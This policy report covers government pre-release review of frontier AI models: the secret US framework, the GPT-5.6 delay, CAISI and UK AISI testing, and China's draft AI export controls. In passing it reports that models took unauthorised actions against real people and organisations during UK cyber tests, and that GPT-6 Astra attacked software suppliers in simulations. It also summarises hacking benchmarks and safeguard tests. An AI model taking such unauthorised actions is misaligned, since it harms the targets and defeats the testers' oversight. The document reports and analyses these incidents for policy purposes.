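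OpenAI's announcement and Altman's remarks to his staff give different impressions of the government's role. The announcement said only that OpenAI had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that it sent officials a list. But *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". If so, officials had a veto over individual customers, whereas the order provides only for the two sides to collaborate on choosing partners.

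The restriction lasted about two weeks and probably did OpenAI little harm. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given the company the "green light" for a broad launch. The government does not appear to have published its request, its test results or its reasons for agreeing to the wider release, so outsiders can't tell whether officials found a problem or whether OpenAI changed the model to satisfy them. De Mooy adds that nobody had defined when the review period began, what would justify extending it, or what would happen when it ran out.

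### Rules that only the companies have seen

In early July officials were still discussing benchmarks, timelines and access with the companies. The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that an announcement was expected as soon as the following week. A month later, on August 3, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House also would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

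The order had told officials to design the framework with developers. Yet Semafor reported on August 4 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that day's briefing at the White House. More than ten companies attended, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. They were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so the text may not have been final. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, led the work jointly with Lutnick and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

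Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people who attended or heard about the meeting. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework covers closed models that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told her that nobody had clearly defined either condition. Under the framework, companies should submit a model as close to launch as possible. During the review, the government keeps the model in a high-security environment, logs who uses it and limits the access of the company's own employees.

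The limit on employees would burden AI companies, which use unreleased models in their own work. It would also address the risk that an unreleased model can do damage inside the company that built it, which many earlier proposals ignored. But a company that waits to submit a model for review until it is nearly ready to launch may already have been using it internally for months.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a large gap in a security review, because a developer cannot withdraw an open model once people have copies of it. The exemption also covers the Chinese open models that worry Washington most, though a voluntary American scheme would have had little influence over their developers. Open-model companies disagree about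 whether the exemption helps them. They face fewer obstacles, but customers may come to prefer models that look government-approved.

The White House does not seem to have given a public reason for withholding the framework. It could justify removing a few passages by arguing that a precise definition of a covered model would reveal the classified threshold, but that would hardly justify withholding the whole text. The order requires the benchmarking process to be classified, but not the framework, which officials had already described to a dozen companies.

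Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators had asked for the assessment criteria. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked for the whole framework to be published. They argued that secrecy helps the biggest companies while everyone else has to work without knowing what the framework says (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The framework was still secret on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and in mid-October, when Conner was asking whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would matter to Britain, whose officials also test American models before release.

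No official text of the framework appears to have been published or fully leaked by early December. Protect Democracy's lawsuit may eventually lead to the release of some of it. If officials have revised the framework since August, only they and the companies they told would know.

The White House has put its public efforts into a different agreement. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia signed the accord whose first deadlines his AI task force set in December. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". It covers how companies check themselves but doesn't settle how the government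 should review their models.

### One model's path through the review

Suppose a company has nearly finished a closed model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Its managers want to cooperate but have not attended a briefing. Under the order and the reported contents of the framework, they can count on very little:

| Step | Public standard | Deadline | Written reasons | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
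| The company asks whether its model is covered | Reported criteria only, with key terms undefined | None for the government's answer | Not required | None |
| The NSA director designates the model | None, because the threshold is classified | None | Not required, though officials may share their assessment | None |
| The government tests the model | None, because the tests are classified | 30 days at most | Not required | None |
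| The company releases the model to trusted partners only | No published criteria for choosing partners | None for moving to public release | Not required | None |

The secret text may fill some of these gaps. Even so, a company that has not seen it cannot plan around it.

The company's first difficulty is that the threshold is classified, so it has to ask the government whether its model is covered. The newsletter hightechir observed this in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. If the managers guess that the model falls below the threshold and release it, they may learn otherwise from a letter like the one Anthropic received.

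Once the NSA has the model, the 30-day limit is the company's main protection, but the order does not specify when the 30 days begin. They could begin on the day the company first asks, the day of the designation or the day the testers get access. The order also doesn't set a pass mark or specify what officials should do if the results alarm them. It gives them no power to stop a release, so they would have to ask the company, as they did with OpenAI, or use another law.

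The agencies that test models may also want to use them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a presidential memorandum, signed three days after the order, that directs national security agencies to make the best frontier models widely available to their staff. That instruction gives them a reason to welcome early access whether or not a model is dangerous. The paper also warns that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems would create an attractive target for attackers.

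The last step also affects other organisations. De Mooy estimates that about 100 have approved access. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that should get help with AI tools for cyber defence. But a hospital that wants early access has no published criteria to meet and no decision to appeal.

A large company can take its complaints directly to the White House, as Anthropic did in June, but a start-up probably can't. The lack of an appeal process therefore matters most to the firms that officials did not invite to the briefing.

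### Whether this is licensing

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argues that the government now effectively licenses frontier models. Officials decide which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He accepts that none of these steps is a licensing system by itself, but thinks they amount to one together because the June 12 letter warned every developer what could happen if it refused. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6.

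Conner worries about what a president could do with such a system in secret. Officials could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. They could also demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of release. Conner offers no evidence that either has happened, though an unpublished process might not leave any. He still thinks Congress may need to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model.

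Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation, used nearly the same words as Conner. He told Nolan that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be more burdensome than President Biden's rules. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, called it a system of "soft compliance" in 高's report. She thinks a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk.

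The administration responds that companies take part by choice. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, and the White House described it as a way for developers to "voluntarily share" their models. Officials contrast this with what they call Biden's top-down approach. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in September the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

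The answer is legally correct, because no statute or rule forbids releasing a model without this review. The developer of an open model can ignore it altogether. The June letter is also weaker evidence for Conner than it first appears, because officials had examined Fable 5 before its release and objected to a flaw found afterwards. They were not punishing a company for staying out of the review.

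But this should worry developers more, because taking part did not protect Anthropic. The official who runs export controls has since told Congress that his bureau has tools to deal with companies that ignore the order. No American company is publicly known to have released a model despite a request to delay it. Doing so would be the best test of whether the process is voluntary, but the companies have good commercial reasons not to try.

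For the few companies that make the most capable closed models, the review probably works much like a licence, but without the usual protections. A licensing law would normally specify what an applicant has to prove, set a deadline for the decision and allow an appeal. Because the review is officially voluntary, the government can also argue that it has made no decision for a court to examine. Even companies that oppose licensing might therefore be better off under a proper licensing law.

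### Proposed repairs

De Mooy accepts that the government should look at models with advanced cyber abilities before their release. She proposes five questions that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer, and suggests what good answers would contain:

1. What makes a model covered? The public would know the kinds of capability that trigger a designation, the evidence required and how the NSA director decides.
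2. How long can a review last? It would have a maximum length. When time ran out, the company could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power and explained why.
3. Who gets early access? Officials would publish the criteria.
4. What can a developer do about a wrong decision? It would get a written explanation, with secret details removed, and could appeal to another government authority.
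5. What does the public learn? Officials would announce restrictions promptly and publish yearly figures on how many models they reviewed, how long they took and what they decided.

These proposals would mainly have given people more information about the GPT-5.6 delay. The delay lasted two weeks, so a 30-day maximum would not have shortened it. OpenAI would have learned from a written explanation what the concern was, and the public would have learned from a notice who had asked for the delay and on what basis.

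De Mooy's rule for when time runs out on a review is sensible because it makes officials act openly if they want to keep a model off the market. But its effect depends heavily on the legal power they then choose. The obvious choice is export control, which is largely exempt from court review, so officials could follow her rule exactly and still send another is-informed letter. The rule would protect companies properly only if Congress also changed export law or created a separate power with its own limits.

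The appeal De Mooy proposes has a similar weakness. The president could create one within the executive branch by order, but a later order could abolish it, and a company could not enforce it in court if the order creating it carried the usual disclaimer. De Mooy also overstates her case by listing export controls among the fields where companies already have these rights, since Anthropic had no such appeal in June.

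The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on the NSA. It interprets the order as letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It recommends that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and Pentagon contracts, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

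A second assessor would help most with technical errors. If a benchmark overstates a model's abilities, a second laboratory with access to the classified tests may well notice. It would help less against favouritism or retaliation, because the research centres depend on the Pentagon for contracts and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. In Anthropic's case, the assessor would have been working for the department that was fighting the company in court. Adding an assessor also takes time, which matters if the review lasts only 30 days.

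The federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what each organisation does. This proposal is easier to adopt and has fewer drawbacks. A bank or a water company could see whether it qualified, and Congress could check whether officials had chosen partners that did not qualify.

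The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes going further, with Congress defining each agency's role by statute and CAISI leading the evaluations. An intelligence agency would then no longer make the main judgement. However, CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary signed the June letter, and the administration has reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. A civilian agency given this role would therefore also need a duty to publish.

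Some companies now want a compulsory system. *AI Safety Can't Wait*, published in December 2026 by Microsoft, which attended the August meeting, calls for government testing of the most advanced models before release to become "mandatory under the rule of law". The Congressional Research Service had already suggested in July that Congress consider whether to require such tests, and several bills would replace the framework with a statutory one. A statute could guarantee developers an enforceable deadline and an appeal, which an executive order cannot. It could also make a bad standard harder to correct, which is a reason to let the responsible agency update the technical threshold.

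### What the government could publish

Export control is a useful precedent because it has combined public thresholds with secret assessments for decades. De Mooy points to encryption rules that refer to key length in bits and computer hardware rules that refer to measures of processing performance. A manufacturer can compare its product with the threshold and see whether the rules apply, without knowing how intelligence agencies break codes or which foreign weapons programme wants the chips.

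The comparison works less well for AI capabilities. An engineer can read the length of a key from the design, but must test a model to find out how well it can hack, and the result varies with the test. A company also cannot know the result before it has trained the model. The nearest equivalent to a key length is the amount of computing used in training, which a company can estimate in advance and an official can check. A previous federal threshold was 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵.

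Computing power is a poor measure of danger, though. Developers can stay just under a threshold, more efficient methods can produce more capable models with the same computing power, and cheap additional training can make a finished model much more capable. De Mooy therefore recommends using a public computing threshold only to decide which models officials should review, and classified tests to decide which are dangerous. This would still miss some risky models, but most developers would know whether their model would be reviewed before spending money on training it.

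A public version of the framework could then include nearly everything that is not a test:

- The screening threshold and a general description of the abilities that concern the government, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help. Any capable adversary already knows that governments worry about this.
- The procedure, including who decides, when the 30 days begin, what decisions are possible and how a company can object. None of this would help anyone pass a test.
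- The legal basis for any request to delay or restrict a model.
- The criteria for trusted partners.
- The number of reviews, their length and their outcomes. If there are very few reviews, officials might need to delay the figures so that competitors could not work out a company's launch plans.

Individual test questions, detailed scores and any unpatched software flaws should stay secret. Intelligence about which foreign groups are trying to get a model may need to stay secret for longer.

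It is harder to decide whether to publish the list of trusted partners. Publishing it would be the simplest way to detect favouritism, but foreign spies would also learn which hospitals, banks and utilities have a powerful model that the public cannot yet use. Officials could give the full list to congressional committees straight away and publish it once the model is on general sale.

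## Government testing bodies in the United States and Britain

When officials restrict a model because it is dangerous, they rely on someone's test of what it can do. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, was apparently responsible for the testing for the June letter to Anthropic. A testing body usually supplies evidence and leaves the decision to others, as a forensic laboratory does in a court case. Outsiders can rely on that evidence only if the testers are free to reach and publish unwelcome results.

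The United States and Britain both set up government bodies to test AI models in November 2023, and the two bodies have worked closely together. In June 2026 the White House reportedly told the American body to stop publishing its assessments, and in September it asked companies to withhold new models from the British body until American officials had tested them.

### From compulsory reports to voluntary tests

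The federal government began by requiring companies to report on their own models. Under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, a company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training run, how it protected the weights, and what its own safety tests had found. Officials learned only what the companies had found themselves. In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly, but it never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, which ended the reporting requirement.

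Government testing was voluntary from the start. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a new part of the standards agency NIST, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major models before and after release. Later that year the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published the results.

In October 2024 Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI, a directive aimed mainly at the defence and intelligence agencies. It made the AI Safety Institute the AI companies' main contact for voluntary testing and required it to report its findings to the president. It assigned classified testing to other agencies, including the NSA, which was to test whether models could help with cyberattacks, and the Energy Department, which was to cover nuclear and radiological weapons. A companion framework set rules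 for the security agencies' own use of AI. It banned some uses, such as removing humans from the president's decisions about nuclear weapons, and required agencies to keep an inventory of their high-impact uses.

It is unclear whether agencies still have to follow the memorandum. Trump's order of January 2025 revoked Biden's executive order but not the memorandum. The order also directed the national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which ones to rescind. Trump's own memorandum of June 2026, on getting frontier models to national security staff, covers some of the same subjects and may have replaced the earlier one. Someone who suspects an agency of misusing AI therefore can't easily find out which rules the agency was supposed to follow.

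Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described it as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". The centre changed its name again in autumn 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its current duties, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The centre also works with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies on evaluations. But it must also defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and help ensure that the United States dominates international standards.

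The centre's first large evaluation of a Chinese developer shows why this mix of duties matters. In September 2025 the centre concluded that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Lutnick said in NIST's announcement that "American AI dominates". The finding may well have been right, but readers could reasonably wonder whether the centre would have been able to publish the opposite result.

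In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to let CAISI examine their models before release. Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that officials would not block releases, though their reviews could affect how and when a model came out. Later that month, the Commerce Department took down the part of its website describing these agreements and gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

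The centre has had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which was then suing the Pentagon. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been running both the centre and his own agency. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

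Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the centre more influence and money. It could also make it harder for staff to report that a model is safe when the White House wants to restrict it, or dangerous when the White House wants it released. An informal arrangement also leaves few records for an inspector general to examine.

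### The order to stop publishing

The Wall Street Journal reported on June 9, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. The Journal named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The reported reason was growing concern that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. CAISI was to continue testing for the government's own use.

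No official seems to have publicly confirmed the instruction. When the Journal asked about it, a White House spokeswoman said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, responded to the report with a June 26 letter to Cairncross, asking the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

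NIST's website lists three assessments of Chinese models that the centre has published since the reported instruction: Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 after its release in August. The centre has also published a draft guideline on measuring how much AI helps people with a task, which is open for comment until February 2027. The Associated Press's statement in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad.

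The list includes no separate assessment of an American model since June. Most likely, the instruction was real, and officials either limited it to American models or soon relaxed it for Chinese ones. The instruction may have changed less than one would think from the headlines, because CAISI's earlier full assessments were also mostly of Chinese models. The joint reports on Claude and o1 date from 2024.

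CAISI still publishes some results for American models as comparisons. Its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, shows how well Anthropic's Mythos Preview exploits software flaws. It is hard to see why the same score would be too dangerous to publish in a report about an American model.

CAISI may also have changed what it publishes about Chinese models. In August the House Democrat Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to the Commerce Department about reports that the centre had dropped its findings on content manipulation. The published evaluations fit those reports. The 2025 DeepSeek evaluation covered censorship, while the GLM-5.2 assessment has sections on general ability, hacking, security and safeguards, but none on censorship or propaganda. CAISI could have left these topics out for an ordinary reason, such as a lack of staff.

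### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No statute created it, and it has no legal power to demand a model or stop a release. In 2024 ministers said they would legislate to make companies' promises on testing binding and to move the institute to arm's length from the government. No such law appears to have passed, so its staff are still civil servants working for a minister, who could change their instructions without asking Parliament.

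Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gets access to models by agreement with their developers. Leading developers accepted the idea of government testing at the AI summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. By the end of 2025, according to AISI's review of the year, the British government had signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that included commitments to work with the institute. The memoranda also cover matters such as investment and the use of AI in public services, so the government is trying to attract the same companies whose models it tests.

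The institute has close links with the security services. Ministers changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025 to emphasise crime and national security, and said it would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The institute also shares work with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Adam Beaumont, the institute's director in late 2025, was previously GCHQ's chief AI officer. These links give the testers expert knowledge of real attackers. They also mean that some of the work is probably secret, and outsiders cannot know how much.

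Even so, the institute publishes more about American models than the American centre does. AISI's website lists evaluations from spring 2026 of the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In September the institute reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, brings together results from two years of testing.

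In August the British testing body also disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its own cyber tests. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that the body changed its testing procedures as a result. In October it published an account of the security changes and an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. A testing body can evidently cause harm itself, so somebody needs to be able to question it too.

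In September the UK AI Security Institute lost access to at least one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, for reasons that had little to do with its conduct. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from Cairncross's office. An official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing models with partners, and gave this reason: "Because they're American companies".

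The reason is understandable if a new model can find flaws in American networks, but it does not explain why two close allies could not test at the same time. Officials cited no legal power for the request, and the companies had nobody to appeal to. The White House withdrew the request within about three weeks of the first press reports, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters summary of a Telegraph story. The British institute's access thus depends on the goodwill of American officials as well as American companies, and Parliament cannot question those officials.

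### Who in Parliament can ask questions

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which monitors the institute's department, is the main review body. It can hold public hearings, call for documents and ask the institute's director to give evidence. Under long-standing government guidance, however, civil servants speak to committees on behalf of their ministers and can decline to discuss national security matters. The director therefore could not readily tell the committee that a minister had suppressed a finding. The National Audit Office can examine how the institute spends its money, but it reports to a different committee, Public Accounts.

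Neither Commons committee routinely sees secret intelligence. That is the job of the Intelligence and Security Committee, which has nine members from both Houses. The prime minister nominates them and Parliament appoints them. Its powers come from the Justice and Security Act 2013, which limits it in several ways:

- It oversees MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. It can look at other parts of government only where a memorandum of understanding with the prime minister allows it. That memorandum dates from 2013, a decade before the institute existed, and the committee has complained for years that the government has not kept it up to date.
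- It can't normally investigate an operation that is still going on.
- A secretary of state can refuse to give it some sensitive information.
- The prime minister can remove material from its reports before publication, though each report must disclose that something is missing.

Suppose GCHQ gave the institute secret evidence that a model was dangerous, and ministers used the institute's result to press a company for a delay. The Intelligence and Security Committee could ask GCHQ about its evidence but might have no right to question the institute, while the science committee, which could question the institute, would not see the evidence. The government could close most of this gap without a new law by adding the institute's classified work to the memorandum.

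### Two published assessments

The two bodies' methods are easiest to compare in two assessments from July 2026, the first by CAISI alone and the second a joint project.

CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open model, so the testers downloaded it and ran it on their own servers. They checked their set-up by reproducing two scores Z.ai had reported. They then gave the model nine standard sets of problems in hacking, programming, science and mathematics, and tested its safeguards separately.

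One of the hacking tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable copy of the software and has to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview and 40.7% for GPT-5.5. For these tests, CAISI used versions of the American models with some outer safeguards turned off, which it could hardly have obtained without the developers' help.

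In tests of its safeguards, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working attack step by step.

The second assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), is much shorter and covers only hacking. The testers published it a week after Moonshot released the model, before the weights were due to become public. The way the model was hosted limited what they could run. They added a test called "The Last Ones", which simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

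| | GLM-5.2 (CAISI) | Kimi K3 (both bodies) |
|---|---|---|
| Published | July 17 | July 23 |
| Scope | General ability, hacking, resistance to hijacking, safeguards | Hacking, with a brief finding on safeguards |
| ExploitBench score | 21.4% | 32% |
| Simulated network attack | Not in this assessment | Step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models; finished in 1 of 10 attempts |
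| Main conclusion | Hacking ability similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February | Well below the best American models, but better than GLM-5.2 |
| Kept back | The problems in one programming test, the hijacking test, and the malicious and biological requests | Details of the private tests, and the names of the American models behind the network averages |

The testers acknowledged limits to their work, including that the simulated network had no defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Kimi K3's success there shows that it can attack a small, badly protected network once someone gives it a way in, but not that it could break into a well-defended one such as a bank's.

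Because both bodies publish their findings, outsiders can compare them. In a separate study, AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and another open model performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. This roughly agrees with CAISI's comparison with Opus 4.6, which implies a gap of about four months. However, the joint assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, slightly higher than CAISI's figure from the same month, and does not explain the difference. The difference is probably due to settings and doesn't affect the conclusion, but outsiders could not have questioned it if the figures had been secret.

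Other findings are harder to check. Z.ai had ranked GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI wrote and has not released. Keeping the test private stops developers from training on it, but also prevents Z.ai from checking the result. Another trusted laboratory could resolve the disagreement by running the test in confidence.

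### What publication risks

Publishing test results can help attackers. A criminal who reads that GLM-5.2 never refused to build an attack learns which free model to download. For a model on restricted release, even a general score could help foreign intelligence agencies identify which company's weights are most worth stealing.

These risks vary greatly with the model. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and find out in an afternoon whether it refuses harmful requests, so CAISI's report gave criminals very little new information. When a closed model has a flaw, secrecy protects users until the developer fixes it. In 2025, government testers gave OpenAI insights into two new vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop. Software researchers have long handled such cases by telling the maker first and the public later, which suggests delaying publication rather than preventing it.

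A testing body could also lose its access to models. Companies provide unreleased models voluntarily, sometimes with safeguards removed, and a company that expects a damaging report in launch week may decide not to provide its model. But the British institute has criticised named American models for months, and there is no public sign that a company has withdrawn because of it. The White House caused the interruption in September and gave a different reason. OpenAI has asked policymakers to strengthen CAISI. Testers might also soften or leave out findings to keep a company's cooperation, and the public would have no way to notice. A legal right of access would give them less reason to do this.

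De Mooy's proposal would disclose the length and outcome of reviews but keep specific technical findings secret. Senator Budd's letter gives a practical reason to publish more. Other researchers build on CAISI's work, and businesses use its reports on Chinese models to avoid unsafe products.

The outcome alone would not be enough for accountability, though. In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, both cited CAISI, whose assessment was not public. CAISI could have cleared up much of the confusion by publishing one page with the dates of its tests, the model version, whether the safeguards were on, and its overall judgement. These details would not have shown an attacker how to get past the safeguards.

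## China's security controls on AI companies and technology

In October 2026 the Chinese government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft includes the kind of technical thresholds for AI models that American officials keep classified. Six months earlier, another Chinese body had cancelled Meta's purchase of the AI company Manus in a one-sentence decision that gave no reasons. Whether a company can challenge such a decision depends mostly on which law officials used.

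### The bodies that decide

Several bodies make security decisions about AI, and their powers overlap:

- The Ministry of Commerce controls exports. Together with the Ministry of Science and Technology, it keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export at all, or may export only with a licence. It also runs a separate system for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses.
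- The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, houses the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks. It leads that work jointly with the commerce ministry under 发展改革委、商务部's *外商投资安全审查办法* (2020), the rules on security review.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates online services and data. Developers have to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The agency also questions foreign suppliers. In July 2025 it summoned the American chip company Nvidia over alleged security flaws in its H20 chips.
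- The Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence service, investigates espionage. The Counter-Espionage Law lets it bar citizens from leaving the country if it thinks they would harm national security abroad.
- Communist Party commissions set the policy that all these bodies carry out. Xi Jinping chairs the commissions for national security and for cyberspace.

The party and the state are hard to separate. The Cyberspace Administration and the office of the party's cyberspace commission, for example, are one body with two names. The distinction still matters in law, because a company can sue a ministry but not a party commission. If a commission makes a decision and a ministry signs it, a judge can examine only the ministry's part.

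### The draft list of October 2026

*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a joint announcement that China's commerce and science ministries issued on October 16, would add 40 technologies to the export catalogue. Companies could not export 14 of them and would need a licence to export the other 26. Of the 40, 23 are AI technologies, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The rest concern biomedicine and solar power.

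A commerce ministry spokesperson explained the export controls in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a Q&A from the state broadcaster. The spokesperson said that some of the technologies, such as AI that writes and alters malicious code by itself, could help someone attack critical infrastructure, and that the controls follow international practice and target no particular country. The risk to infrastructure explains the ban on malicious code well, but it is a weaker explanation for controlling the best general-purpose models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) puts more weight on competition with Washington.

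The thresholds are fairly precise. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, reports that the ban would cover models trained on what China classes as core national data, and high-performance agents for sensitive users such as the armed forces. A company would need a licence for the core technology of any model that meets one of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it, the same figure as in President Biden's abandoned reporting rule;
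- it has at least two trillion parameters, or weights;
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

A developer can work out the first two before training begins. The third depends on its competitors and on whose ranking officials use. Agents have their own thresholds, including the ability to split a job into at least 20 steps and complete at least 90% of them.

Technology that is already public, through open-source release or academic papers, is exempt. 荣 applies this exemption to individual models. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 has more than two trillion parameters and is closed, so the exemption would not cover it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max also exceed the size threshold, but their open versions are exempt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is smaller, at 1.6 trillion parameters. Its ranking would bring it under the controls, but it is exempt because anyone can already download it.

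The exemption does not quite cover a company about to release a listed model openly for the first time. The ministry proposes an "automatic licence" for open-sourcing AI technology and promises to grant it almost as soon as the company applies. The requirement is a light burden, but it could give officials advance notice of a release.

Under the Chinese ministry's draft, using a model over the internet does not count as exporting it, a question the American letter to Anthropic left open. Foreigners could keep using a restricted Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface. A company would need a licence to install the model on a customer's servers abroad, but could get one automatically if it used its own overseas cloud.

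Ordinary licences take longer. Under China's regulations on technology trade, a company first applies for permission to negotiate, and officials have 30 working days to decide. The company may hold substantive talks with the buyer only after it receives permission, and it needs a second approval once it has a contract. Officials can therefore review and stop a deal before the parties have agreed on it.

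Companies do not yet need these licences for the new items, but since October 16 they have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of them. They must name the recipient and the country, describe the technology and its use, and estimate the price. The duty covers selling the technology, licensing it for use abroad, and any deal that gives a foreigner control of its Chinese owner. It also covers deals already under way and anything else the ministry specifies by notice. Each company must judge for itself whether it is affected.

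The announcement does not provide for officials to refuse a registration, but failing to register is risky. The ministry based the duty partly on Article 18 of the Foreign Trade Law, and anyone who breaches a measure under that article can be fined up to five times their illegal gains and banned from technology trade for up to three years.

The public had from October 16 to November 15 to comment on the list. The registration duty was already in force, so outsiders could not comment on it beforehand. The ministry says it consulted research institutes, industry bodies and major companies before publishing the draft. Reuters had reported in July, according to AsiaOne, that officials were discussing with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The draft would not restrict most such access. The companies may have persuaded officials, but outsiders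 have no good way of finding out because the ministries have not promised to publish the comments or respond to them.

No final list appears to have come out by early December 2026. Publication by then would have been unusually fast. The previous revision went out for comment in January 2025, and the ministries adopted it that July in 商务部、科技部's *关于调整发布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告* (2025).

### Meta's purchase of Manus

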